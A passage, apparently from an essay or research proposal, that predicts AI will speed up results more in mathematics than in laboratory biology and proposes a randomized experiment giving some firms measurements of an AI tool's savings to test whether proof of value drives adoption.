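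| Science | AI speeds up finished results much more in mathematics than in laboratory biology | the two speed up equally |

The thresholds are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance prevents either side from moving them later. Even if the result is clear, firms might have adopted AI for work that a program can grade simply because AI improves fastest at that work and so does it better, not because they cared about proof of value.

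Researchers could separate the two explanations by offering the same AI tool to similar firms and giving a randomly chosen half reliable measurements of what it saved. If proof of value drives adoption, the firms given measurements should use a profitable tool more heavily than the others a year later, and drop an unprofitable one sooner.
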